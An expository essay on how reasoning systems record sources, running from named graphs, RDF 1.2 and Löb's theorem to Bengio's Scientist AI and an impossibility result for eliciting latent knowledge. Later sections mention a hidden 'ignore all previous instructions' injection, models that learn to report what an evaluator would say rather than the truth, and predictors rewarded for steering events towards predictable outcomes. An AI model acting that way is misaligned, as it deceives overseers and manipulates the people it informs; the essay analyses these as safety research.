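A forger could publish the same three lines, but they wouldn't make the graph a warrant unless the council had authorized it, just as printing Frege's judgement stroke in a novel doesn't make the novelist assert anything. Carroll and colleagues say that whether a graph is a warrant depends only on whether the authorization took place, though a reader will want some way to check. They add that even a genuine warrant makes it true only that the council asserted the graph, not that the graph is true.

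A digital signature allows the check, but it can't cover the triple that stores the signature in the graph, because nobody can calculate the signature until the rest of the graph is complete. Leaving that triple out does no harm, since altering it would only make the signature fail. The reader also needs a certificate connecting the signature to the council, and another organization vouches for that certificate. In the procedure that Carroll and colleagues describe, the reader follows the certificates until she reaches somebody she trusts.

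For readers who trust everyone, they sketch a procedure for deciding which graphs to accept:

1. Start with no accepted graphs.
2. Choose a graph and provisionally add its contents to what has been accepted so far.
3. If the result implies that somebody asserted the graph, keep it. If not, take it out and try another.
4. Repeat until no more graphs pass.

The first graph to pass must assert itself, because no other graph has passed yet that could assert it. Two graphs that assert each other but not themselves can therefore never pass. Carroll and colleagues admit that this pair would meet the policy if the reader accepted both graphs at once. They exclude it because people are less likely to understand mutual assertion, not because they share Doyle's objection to circles.

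Other readers will want stricter policies. Suggestions include believing whatever at least five independent sources have stated and distrusting everything a vendor says about a competitor. Carroll and colleagues decline to choose between policies. On their account, a collection of n graphs has 2ⁿ possible meanings, depending on which graphs the reader accepts. Once she has accepted some, the program merges them into one graph and reasons from their contents as plain claims, so her choice of graphs also detaches the claims from their sources.

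### PROV and RDF 1.2

W3C's provenance standard, PROV, uses named bundles so that provenance records can have provenance themselves. W3C's *Using graphs to model Accounts* gives an example from the drafting of the standard, in which a graph of 13 triples holds some provenance records. The graph's name is a "hash", a short code calculated from the triples, and further statements give the number of triples and where to download them.

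A name of this kind works more like a quotation than like Ana's line numbers. Changing the graph changes the hash, so in practice nobody can write a graph that contains its own name, two graphs that contain each other's names, or any longer loop. If every description of a graph goes into another graph with its own hash, there will always be an outermost graph that nobody has described.

RDF 1.2, a revision of the format, deals with single statements. RDF has had a way to make statements about statements since its first draft, but KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, explains that it stayed unpopular because it was cumbersome and nobody had properly defined its meaning. In RDF 1.2, one triple can contain another as its object. The inner triple is asserted only if it also appears separately in the graph. Ana could store "The newspaper says that the bridge is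 closed" without storing "The bridge is closed", and adding the second statement would be detachment. A triple's presence in the graph thus marks it as asserted, as Frege's stroke did for a line as a whole.

Lassila (2026), one of the working group's chairs, announced that its first two specifications, on the data model and its semantics, reached "Candidate Recommendation" in April 2026. At this stage W3C collects experience from people building the software. W3C requires at least two independent implementations to pass every test before the semantics can go further. For the data model, W3C's *Candidate Recommendation Snapshot* gave 5 May 2026 as the earliest date for final approval. W3C published a draft guide to the changes on 14 July, according to CADE's *W3C publishes draft guide to changes in RDF 1.2* (2026).

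### Which view each system resembles

| System | Where the chain stops | What happens to a bare loop | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's system | A premise with an empty justification, or a default that nothing has defeated | It gives no support | The chain must end in unattributed claims |
| De Kleer's system | A decision to assume something, labelled with itself | It means only "if A, then A" | Every record is open to revision |
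| Provenance semirings | A row tagged with its own name | It comes to zero | The chain must end, although the series of derivations need not |
| Named graphs | A graph that asserts itself and that a reader accepts | A graph may vouch for itself | Every record names its source and is open to revision |

Doyle's system is the most like Aristotle's, since every belief in it traces back to defaults or to premises the program didn't derive. But Ana can withdraw a premise at any time, so a premise needn't be certain or better known than what follows from it. De Kleer's system is closer to what Carnap described, where people decide which sentences to treat as protocols. The program can work out the consequences of contradictory assumptions side by side without having to commit to any of them.

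The series for p has infinitely many terms, and the database can handle all of them, but each term is a finite derivation that ends with the clerk's entry. If x is 0, the whole series is 0. The semirings therefore don't support Klein's view that the chain is endless and harmless, because he needed a single chain of reasons with no last member.

Named graphs combine two of the views. A reader who decides what to accept by looking at names and signatures, and who may change her mind, is doing what Neurath recommended. But whether the council's graph is a genuine warrant depends on what the council did, not on whether anyone recorded or checked it. Alston said much the same about justified belief. An ordinary database with no provenance would be a purer example of the view that a sound belief needs no record of its source. Such a database works well until someone has to find the rows that came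 from a bad source.

Three of the four systems meet the strong rule, in a sense, by letting an item be its own source. For de Kleer's assumptions and the rows of a database, this only gives the item a name that can appear in other tags. It doesn't record where the item came from. A self-asserting graph names an authority, so it gives information about its origin, but only if the graph is genuine.

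In all of these systems, the rules of inference are easier to overlook than the premises. Suppose Ana read the website correctly, but it is showing last year's notices. Then c is true, because the website does say that the bridge is closed, so setting c to 0 would be a mistake. But c no longer gives her any reason to believe q. The rule that the program may believe the website has failed, and that rule appears in neither {{a, b}, {c}} nor ab + c.

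Ana can add the rule as a further item, w, "The website is right about closures." The label becomes {{a, b}, {c, w}}, the tag becomes ab + cw, and she can withdraw w on its own. But the program now infers q from c and w using another implication, "if c and w, then q", which also has no tag. De Kleer lets the reasoning program attach a note to each justification about its source, but the system doesn't use the note when it calculates a label. If Ana kept adding such implications as items, she would never finish, as with the Tortoise's notebook, so at some point the program has to apply a rule that it doesn't list. The designer therefore has to guess which rules somebody may later want to withdraw. Doyle's outlist would have caught the old notices only if someone had thought to put "The website is out of date" on it.

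## Whether a reasoning system can accept its own outputs as true

A designer could easily leave out the rule that whatever the program has derived is true. Doyle's system doesn't need this rule, because once it has derived q, it uses q. But suppose Ana wants a source tag on everything, including what the program works out for itself. The program then stores "This program has proved q" in place of q, and it needs a way to get from that record to q. The logician Martin Löb showed that no consistent theory of arithmetic can prove in general that this step is safe, even though a proof seems to be the best source there is.

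### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory of arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to number sentences and proofs, so that "x is a proof of p" becomes a statement about numbers, like "x is divisible by 7". Here □p means "some number encodes a proof of p in T", and p → q means "if p, then q". The sentence □p is an attributed claim whose source is T itself, and the step from □p to p is detachment.

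Gödel had constructed a sentence that is true exactly if T doesn't prove it. Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that is true exactly if T *does* prove it. It would be true if T proved it and false if T didn't, and neither possibility looks absurd. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove it, because of a more general result:

If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

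The proof relies on three facts about T:

- **Fact 1.** If T proves p, then T proves □p. (A proof is finite, so T can check it.)
- **Fact 2.** T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- **Fact 3.** T proves □p → □□p.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A sentence can't quote itself, but it can refer to itself by number, like the lines in Ana's notebook. Löb uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then p". In symbols, ψ is □ψ → p. Now suppose T proves □p → p.

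1. Since ψ is the sentence □ψ → p, T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → p).
2. By fact 2, T proves □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p).
3. By fact 3, T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Combining this with the first two steps, T proves □ψ → □p.
4. By assumption, T proves □p → p. So T proves □ψ → p.
5. But □ψ → p is ψ itself, so T has proved ψ.
6. By fact 1, T proves □ψ. Together with step 4, this gives p.

At his referee's suggestion, Löb added a parallel paradox in ordinary language. Take any sentence A, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what B says holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true, which is exactly what B says. Therefore B is true, and so is A, whatever A was. In the arithmetical version, supposing □ψ yields only □p, and T needs the assumption in step 4 to get from □p to p. If T could make that step for every sentence p, it could prove every sentence by this argument.

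### What a blanket policy would prove

Suppose a designer gives a theorem-proving program the axiom "If this program proves p, then p" for every sentence p, where "this program" includes the new axioms. By Löb's theorem, the program then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory can prove "If this theory proves p, then p" only when it already proves p, which makes the implication redundant.

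When p is 0 = 1, the statement □p → p means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. The theorem then reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

T doesn't prove the general principle, but that doesn't make its results doubtful. If all T's axioms are true, then everything it proves is true, and anyone who knows this about T can accept p on learning that T has proved it.

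Even so, it would be risky to let a program conclude p whenever it derives "This program has proved p". Let U be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is U, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But U proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in Peano arithmetic, and therefore in U. No such proof exists, so a program that reasoned in U and concluded 0 = 1 from this result would make a consistent theory inconsistent.

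### A tag that names the proof

A record that identifies the proof behaves differently. Let n be a particular number, such as 4,817. For any n and any p, T proves

n is a proof of p → p

If n is a proof of p, then T proves p, so it also proves "if n is a proof of p, then p". If n is not a proof of p, T can check this by a finite calculation, and the "if" sentence is true because its first half is false. Neither case requires T to assume that everything it proves is true.

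For each particular number n, T proves "if n is a proof of p, then p", but it can't combine these infinitely many results into one proof covering every number. The general statement, "for every n, if n is a proof of p, then p", is equivalent to □p → p, so Löb's theorem applies to it. Even U cannot prove a false claim about whether a particular number is a proof of p. If U proved that 4,817 was a proof of 0 = 1 when it wasn't, U would also prove the opposite by calculation, and so would be inconsistent.

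So the program can safely detach q from "Proof 4,817 proves q", because it can check the steps of that proof and rely on its axioms and rules rather than on an assumption that it is reliable. It can't safely detach q from "This program has proved q", which doesn't identify the proof. Burge's mathematician likewise relied on her earlier result, not on a premise about her memory.

### A logic of tags

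Justification logic bases a general system on this difference between tags. In 1933 Gödel proposed that a logic containing the principle □F → F could describe provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) explains that he saw □ could not then mean "provable in a given theory", since the theory would have to prove its own consistency. In a lecture in 1938 he suggested using statements of the form "t is a proof of F" instead. The lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Sergei Artemov had independently worked out such a logic.

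In this logic t:F means that t is a justification for F. Three of its principles are:

- **Application.** s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G)
- **Factivity.** t:F → F
- **Positive introspection.** t:F → !t:(t:F)

The first principle combines tags. If s justifies "If the river is above two metres, the bridge is closed" and t justifies "The river is above two metres", then s·t justifies "The bridge is closed". Unlike the tag ab in Ana's database, s·t shows which item was the rule and which was the fact. The second principle, detachment, holds for proofs because t stands for a particular proof, but it fails for newspapers, and the basic versions of the logic leave it out. In the third principle, !t is evidence that t justifies F, such as a referee's report on a proof or the output of a program that checked it.

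The tags also distinguish different justifications for the same belief. Suppose Ana drives through a district full of papier-mâché barns and sees a real red barn. She seems to know that it is a red barn, since none of the fakes is red. But if she believes it is a barn just because it looks like one, she doesn't seem to know it, since a fake would have looked like one too. This is puzzling, because "It is a red barn" implies "It is a barn". In justification logic, she has two justifications for "It is a barn": one derived from "It is a red barn", which gives her knowledge, and one based on a barn-like appearance, which doesn't.

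The axioms need tags as well. A constant e₁ stands for a justification that the logic doesn't analyse any further, so the justification of an axiom A is written e₁:A. This is a new assumption, and a second constant can justify it:

A

e₁:A

e₂:(e₁:A)

…

If every line of this series is an axiom, then whenever the logic proves F, it also proves t:F for some t. Its theorems therefore satisfy the strong rule, under which every stored sentence has a stored tag. This is possible because a logic can have infinitely many theorems that nobody has written down. A written derivation is finite, and its last line may be F, t:F or !t:(t:F), but no tag encloses the whole line. Logicians mark a theorem with the sign ⊢, which comes from Frege's judgement stroke and stands to the left of all the tags.

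An agent without any constants cannot prove t:F for any t and F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this agent "absolutely skeptical". It can still conclude that if x justifies A and y justifies B, then some combination of x and y justifies F. De Kleer's labels recorded the same kind of conditional conclusion.

### Trust added in stages

Somebody who accepts a theory can add the missing principle from outside. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ consists of T₀ and, for every sentence p, the axiom "If T₀ proves p, then p." These axioms don't lead to Löb's contradiction, because they are about T₀, not T₁. Logicians call them reflection principles, and McCarthy thought his program would need such principles to leave its outer context. T₁ is stronger than T₀, since it proves that T₀ is consistent, but it can't prove the corresponding principle about itself. T₂ adds that principle about T₁,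 and so on.

Alan Turing studied such series in 1939 and continued them past every finite stage. T_ω combines all the finite stages T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, and the next theory, T_{ω+1}, adds trust in T_ω. Turing proved that a series of this kind can establish any true statement that every number has a certain property, provided a computer can check the property for each number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it is true, some version of T_{ω+1} proves it.

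This sounds as if enough trust in oneself could settle deep questions about numbers, but the proof relies on a trick. The axioms of T_{ω+1} have to describe T_ω somehow, and a program that lists the theories in it will do:

1. Given a number n, the program checks Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to n.
2. If it finds no exception, it lists Tₙ. If it finds one, it lists T_{ω+1} itself.
3. If there were an exception, T_ω would therefore contain T_{ω+1}, which proves that T_ω is consistent. T_ω would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.
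4. But T_{ω+1} proves that T_ω is consistent, so it concludes that there is no exception.

If the conjecture is true, the program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, as it should. But nobody can know that it does without already knowing that the conjecture is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the infinitely many earlier statements of trust play no part in the proof, and that a similarly odd description of T₀'s axioms would also have worked.

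Turing hoped that his series would also prove more complicated truths. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it doesn't prove all of them, but that with a stronger principle, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. For any property φ that arithmetic can express, the new principle is "For every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)." This lets the next theory move from "T proves φ of each number" to "φ holds of every number", even though T may not prove the general statement. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) shows that a suitable ordering of ω + 1 steps is enough for a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…".

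What the series proves again depends mostly on the choice of ordering. The mailing-list post *Consistency of formal systems* notes that Feferman and Clifford Spector found other ways of continuing the series that do not prove some true statements as simple in form as Goldbach's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognizing a stage that proves a given statement is at least as hard as recognizing that the statement is true. Adding one layer of trust at a time is reasonable for someone who already accepts the theory below it. But each layer contains new unattributed axioms, and the series gives no independent way to tell which descriptions of it to accept.

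### Self-trust with probabilities

A theory either proves a statement or doesn't, but a reasoner could regard its own conclusions as probably right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that does something like this. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, while a slower process proves theorems one by one.

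"Logical Induction" treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A sequence of prices is a "logical inductor" if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy, and risking only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits from it. For example, if the price of "The nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares for every n. With no efficient way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

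Several forms of self-trust follow from this condition. Today's probability approaches the average of the probabilities the inductor expects to have later. If it thinks tomorrow's probability for a sentence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, today's should be about 0.6. The main result is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

Even if the inductor now assigns φ a low probability, its probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95%, is still at least about 95%.

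The result has to be approximate. Let φ be "My later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5." φ is false if the later probability is 0.5 or more, so given that it will be, the inductor should give φ a probability of about zero. An exact rule would require at least 0.5, which would be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, in which a case just above the threshold counts only partly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs. Given only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, and not the exact value, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

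The inductor's confidence in Peano arithmetic is limited in a similar way. Its probability that no proof of a contradiction exists below a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows very fast from day to day. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no such proof exists at any length, does not approach 1, because the axioms don't imply it.

These results avoid Löb's conclusion because the inductor has no axiom that its later beliefs are true. People proved, from outside the inductor, that its probabilities would come to fit together in this way. The probabilities are about φ and carry no tag.

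Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its good properties hold only in the long run, and they have only poor bounds on how long that takes. If all of a logical inductor's probabilities were set to zero on day 23, it would still count as a logical inductor. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs on any particular day deserve trust.

### Formal theories and trained models

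None of these theorems applies directly to a trained model, such as a program that learned from examples to continue text. Löb's theorem is about what follows from fixed axioms under fixed rules, and a trained model's outputs are not theorems in this sense. They may contradict each other without committing the model to every other sentence, so a model can represent its own answers as mostly right without Löb's argument turning that into a proof of 0 = 1. People can test whether the answers are mostly right by comparing them with the facts.

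Löb's theorem does apply if the model operates a formal prover, in which case it restricts the prover's axioms. The distinction between the two kinds of record also applies to the model, though as practical advice and not as a theorem. If a model writes out a formal proof, a separate program can check the steps, so nobody needs to judge the model's general reliability. If it writes only "I have checked this", people need to know how often such reports are right. An argument in ordinary prose falls in between, because readers can go through it but cannot check each step mechanically, and a model that rereads its own argument may repeat its mistake.

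The results about logical inductors carry over even less. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities will withstand every efficient trader, and no finite test could show that they do, because changing the probabilities on finitely many days doesn't affect whether something is a logical inductor.

In *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, Gaifman (2000) thinks Gödel's theorem supports the conclusion that if some computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. He rejects the argument that the theorem shows human reasoning cannot be the work of a computer.

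## A proposal to train a predictor on attributed statements

Most language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Sentences from an encyclopedia and from a hoax website reach the model in the same form, and in both cases it learns to predict what a person would write next. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to train a model on records that nearly all carry a source tag. He calls the design Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

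The design centers on a program called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. This probability should match the one an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and applying Bayes' theorem to all the training records. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the records, and not on the consequences of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance if the records are misleading.

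### Two kinds of record

Before training, software converts every source into records of two kinds:

- A **communication act** records that a named person or organization uttered something, along with the source, the venue and the time.
- A **factual observation** records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement.

By default, the proposal records a statement as a communication act. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version, Bengio (2025) called this step the "truthification pipeline" because it turns a sentence that may be false into one that is true. He counted both tweets and claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

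The 2026 paper takes an example from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, which stated in 2025, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The record that the list stated this is true, because the society did publish the sentence. The claim about the Earth becomes a hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other records.

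The same conversion works for sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes the statement that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" A hidden instruction on a web page to ignore all previous instructions becomes the statement that somebody wrote those words, which gives the system no reason to obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partly protect against such attacks.

### From “someone wrote x” to x

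A program could become good at predicting who writes what without having any view about whether the Earth is accelerating upward. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Predictor to consider the claim itself. They do this with a latent variable, meaning one whose value no record gives:

1. The training data contain the record "A wrote x".
2. A second program, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain why A wrote x. It must include "x is true". It may add others, such as "A belongs to a group that believes x".
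3. The Predictor gives these statements probabilities, and uses them to estimate how likely A was to write x.
4. Training adjusts the Predictor so that its probabilities fit the records and one another better.

Afterwards, anyone can ask for the probability of x without mentioning A. Ana took this step when she went from the newspaper's forecast to a 0.75 probability of rain.

The source tag affects the result because some sources would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose the Flat Earth Society would publish its sentence with probability 0.9 if the Earth were accelerating upward, and also with probability 0.9 if it were not. Then

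odds of x after the record = (0.9 / 0.9) × odds of x before it

and the record changes nothing. An observatory that would report an eclipse with probability 0.99 if there was one, and 0.001 if there wasn't, would multiply the odds of an eclipse by 990. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that runs a podcast, Bengio said that the model needn't believe the Earth is flat even if a lot of people say so. The better explanation is that they form a group with false beliefs.

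Ana needed a source for her two rates for the newspaper. The Predictor is supposed to learn such rates along with everything else, by finding causal explanations that account for all the records together. If several explanations fit equally well, the prior gives more probability to those with shorter descriptions.

This preference for short explanations is also why Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to do more than imitate people. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain laboratory reports, textbook passages and customer complaints in several languages. A model that left out the fact would need a separate explanation for each. They also point out that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which cause what people write.

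The Predictor should still be able to imitate people's writing when asked. In his talk, Bengio said that a question about what somebody would write gets the answer an ordinary language model would give, while a question in the factual form gets the system's own belief. He wants to keep the two apart because people's writing expresses their goals and sometimes their attempts to deceive, and a model that imitates it may pick these up.

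Bengio and colleagues say that factual explanations winning out in this way is an assumption that needs testing. Their paper contains arguments and proofs but no experiments. One test they suggest is to ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or about what someone said. Another is to check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also suggest retraining an existing language model on their kind of records, to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

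### The claims with no tag

The Flat Earth record has a tag around the claim about the Earth but none around the whole record, so the system treats it as certain that the society published those words. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that designers would have to secure the recording step, so that text recorded as coming from a web page really comes from that page.

The definition requires a source, a venue and a time only for communication acts, and factual observations don't have the form "s says that q". Neurath would have objected, because he wanted every record of an observation to name the observer so that people could later decide to discard the record.

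The sorting also carries no attribution, since a record's form shows which kind it is but not who decided that or why. Yet the sorting takes judgement, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact that belongs in the factual form. But it is a conclusion from many observations, not an instrument reading, and elsewhere in the paper they treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts.

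They specify only the requirements the sorting has to meet, and say that they don't provide a completed algorithm. They also admit that the sorting may introduce rare errors, and recommend checking suspicious records and being more willing to answer "unknown".

If the software files a sound measurement as a communication act, the Predictor loses some information but can still conclude that the measurement was right. Filing a false claim as a factual observation is much worse, because the ideal reasoner gives that claim a probability of 1 and no later evidence can lower it. However many records conflict with the claim, the reasoner has to look for an explanation of them in which the claim is still true. This is a good reason to make the communication act the default.

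It also means that the ideal reasoner's probabilities rest on certainties, as C. I. Lewis thought everyone's must. Jeffrey's rule was meant for uncertain evidence, but the current design doesn't apply it to the training records. Designers could get some of the same benefit by recording "The thermometer displayed 19°C" instead of "It was 19°C" and letting the Predictor infer the temperature.

The prior also carries no attribution. Bengio and colleagues want it to be broad and neutral, but two priors that look neutral could use different measures of an explanation's length, so the predictor could stop relying on a source sooner under one than under the other.

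Scientist AI therefore illustrates the view that the chain of attributions must end in unattributed claims. Most of its unattributed claims are about what somebody said.

Moral claims are harder to sort because philosophers disagree about whether they are true or false at all, and the design might seem to favor one side. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a particular person said "torture is wrong", which settles how to write the record. But they also require a variable "x is true" whenever a communication act asserts x, and they admit only statements that are either true or false. They reasonably limit their argument for accuracy to claims with a determinate truth value, and say that the system, like human scientists, has no guarantee of reaching the moral truth. Whoever writes the sorting software must still decide whether "Torture is wrong" qualifies as true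 or false, or should be converted, like "Red is the best color", into a statement about the speaker's preferences.

### Statements about its own predictions

People will act on the probabilities the system releases, so the Predictor has to model a world that contains its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues add statements about these predictions in stages. The first stage has ordinary statements, such as "The petrol stations will run out of fuel by Friday." The second adds statements about the probabilities released for first-stage questions. The system writes each probability as a binary number with a fixed number of digits, and each new statement is about one digit. For example, "The first binary digit of the released probability of a shortage is 1" is true if the system released a probability of at least 0.5. The third stage adds statements about the predictions for second-stage statements,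 and the stages continue without end.

Nobody has to store this endless series, because the Predictor only needs to answer questions up to a certain length. McCarthy's extra contexts were harmless for a similar reason. Each statement about a prediction comes at a later stage than the statement being predicted, so no added statement is about the Predictor's prediction for that same statement.

"The system announced 0.9 for a shortage" is an attributed claim. The design has no rule that whatever the system announces is true, so it avoids the problem in Löb's theorem. It still needs a rule for what to infer from an announcement. If Ben hears that an expert on fuel supplies has announced a 90% chance of a shortage, he can infer that she has probably seen low stock figures. If he learns that a typist entered "90%" by accident, he can infer nothing about the stocks, though he might still expect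 drivers who read the number to rush to the pumps.

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat its own announcements the way Ben treats the typist's. In causal models, an announcement is an intervention, meaning that something sets the figure from outside, regardless of the stocks. When the Predictor considers what would happen if the system announced 90%, it may change its expectations about the future but not its beliefs about the past. This prevents the mistake Ana would make if she counted her own expectation of rain as a second report.

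The system can also represent what the ideal reasoner would conclude. The statement "The ideal probability of a shortage is between 0.6 and 0.7" is already true or false, even though the shortage itself is uncertain, because the records and the prior determine that probability. If the Predictor doesn't have enough computing power to work it out, it gives this statement a probability too.

### Predictions that change what they predict

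Suppose that announcing a probability q of a fuel shortage makes some drivers fill their tanks early, so that the real probability becomes

0.2 + 0.7q

If the system announces 0, the probability is 0.2. If it announces 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the announcement was too low. If it announces 0.9, the probability is 0.83, so the announcement was too high. For the announcement to be right once people have reacted to it, q must satisfy

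q = 0.2 + 0.7q

0.3q = 0.2

q = 2/3

Bengio and colleagues call this condition the performative prediction consistency constraint. The system must announce a figure that the Predictor would still give once it accounts for the announcement's effect.

Announcing a self-consistent figure can still do harm. Suppose the probability of a shortage would be 0.2 if the system said nothing and 2/3 if it announced 2/3. The announcement would multiply the odds of a shortage by eight, from 1/4 to 2. The design therefore includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of a specified harm with and without the announcement. The system withholds the announcement if it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by a set amount or more. In this example, the increase is ln 8, or about 2.1.

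Some events have more than one self-consistent prediction. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.9 if the system announces a probability of at least 0.5, because customers will withdraw their money, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would then be correct if announced. The records don't determine which to announce, because the choice affects what happens. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program, the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the figure that makes harm less likely. The announced figure therefore reflects a policy as well as a forecast.

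For other events, no announced probability would be correct. For example, an announcement of 0.5 or more might make people take precautions that cut the risk of an accident to 0.1, while a lower figure would leave it at 0.9. The Scaffold then looks for the figure with the smallest gap between the announced risk and the resulting one, which here is 0.5, still off by 0.4.

Training creates a more serious danger. Suppose designers scored released predictions by what happened afterwards, using the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a shortage, 0 for none), so that lower scores are better. In the fuel example, the expected score for announcing q is

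(0.2 + 0.7q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.7q)q² = 0.2 + 0.3q − 0.4q²

Announcing a probability of 2/3 scores about 0.22. Announcing 1 causes enough panic to make a shortage 90% likely, so it scores 0.1, the best possible score, even though it is overconfident. Training of this kind would reward a system for pushing events towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

Bengio and colleagues propose training a Predictor on a fixed set of records, and they rule out rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its announcements. If someone later records those effects, they may go into the data for a new round of training as ordinary observations. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about what an announcement would cause, because the guardrail depends on those answers.

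### Topics with few factual records

Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most of the training data would be communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that communication acts are usually the only data available on psychology, history, society and what people want, and that the sources often contradict each other. A system trained on thousands of records of the form "A wrote x" about history, but hardly any that state x without attribution, might never learn what an unattributed claim about history means.

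Bengio and colleagues reply that, because the variable is compulsory, the Predictor has to give a probability to the claim itself whenever somebody makes a claim about history, and training adjusts that probability. They also expect the difference between "x" and "A wrote x" to carry over from subjects with plenty of measurements, because people build sentences the same way on every subject.

But the practice is less informative in history than in chemistry. A measurement can show directly that the Predictor was wrong about a compound. The only test of its probability for a claim about a medieval king may be how well that probability helps to explain what people wrote. Another variable, such as "Careful historians would agree that x", might pass that test just as well.

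### The impossibility result

Training a system to report what it believes, including about things its trainers can't check, is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee success. (Francis Rhys Ward is also an author of the Scientist AI paper.)

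In one of their examples, a program learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training. Two policies then get full marks:

- Say whether the code is correct.
- Say what the engineer would say about the code.

The two policies differ only when someone later gives the program code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Under the first policy the program reports the bug, and under the second it says the code is correct. Friedl and colleagues call a program that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator.

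The main theorem generalizes the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well in training. Then the method *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The theorem doesn't show that honest systems are impossible, or how likely a simulator is. Another theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, then every system that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. For instance, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, a system gets the best marks by giving the engineer's answer rather than the correct one.

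Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, citing a 2025 version of the proposal. Whether the results apply to the 2026 version depends on whether the training method is indifferent in their sense. No evaluator marks Scientist AI's answers. Bengio and colleagues also require the training objective to have exactly one best Predictor, which matches the ideal reasoner on every question in a fixed collection, including questions nobody can check. A method that met this requirement and reached that Predictor would not be indifferent between an honest Predictor and a simulator, so Friedl and colleagues' main theorem wouldn't apply.

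The ambiguity returns, however, because the Predictor may learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "Careful experts would agree that x." This reading gives the same answers as the literal one except where experts are wrong and nobody has noticed. The factual observations used in training come from cases that people have verified, so the records may not be enough to show which reading the Predictor has learned.

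Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong reading would be more complicated and would fit badly with the measurements, paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data. This is plausible for the chemical compound, because agreement among experts doesn't explain what an instrument displays. It is less convincing for history, where explaining all the communication acts already requires the Predictor to model in detail what experts say. Asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift. He suggested checking their meaning against an ordinary language model's interpretation. Such a test could catch gross misreadings, but an ordinary language model is itself trained on what people write.

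The theorem also defines an honest answer as the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, whereas the Predictor reports the probabilities themselves. The theorem would need restating to cover Scientist AI exactly, but the ambiguity between truth and expert agreement arises in both cases.

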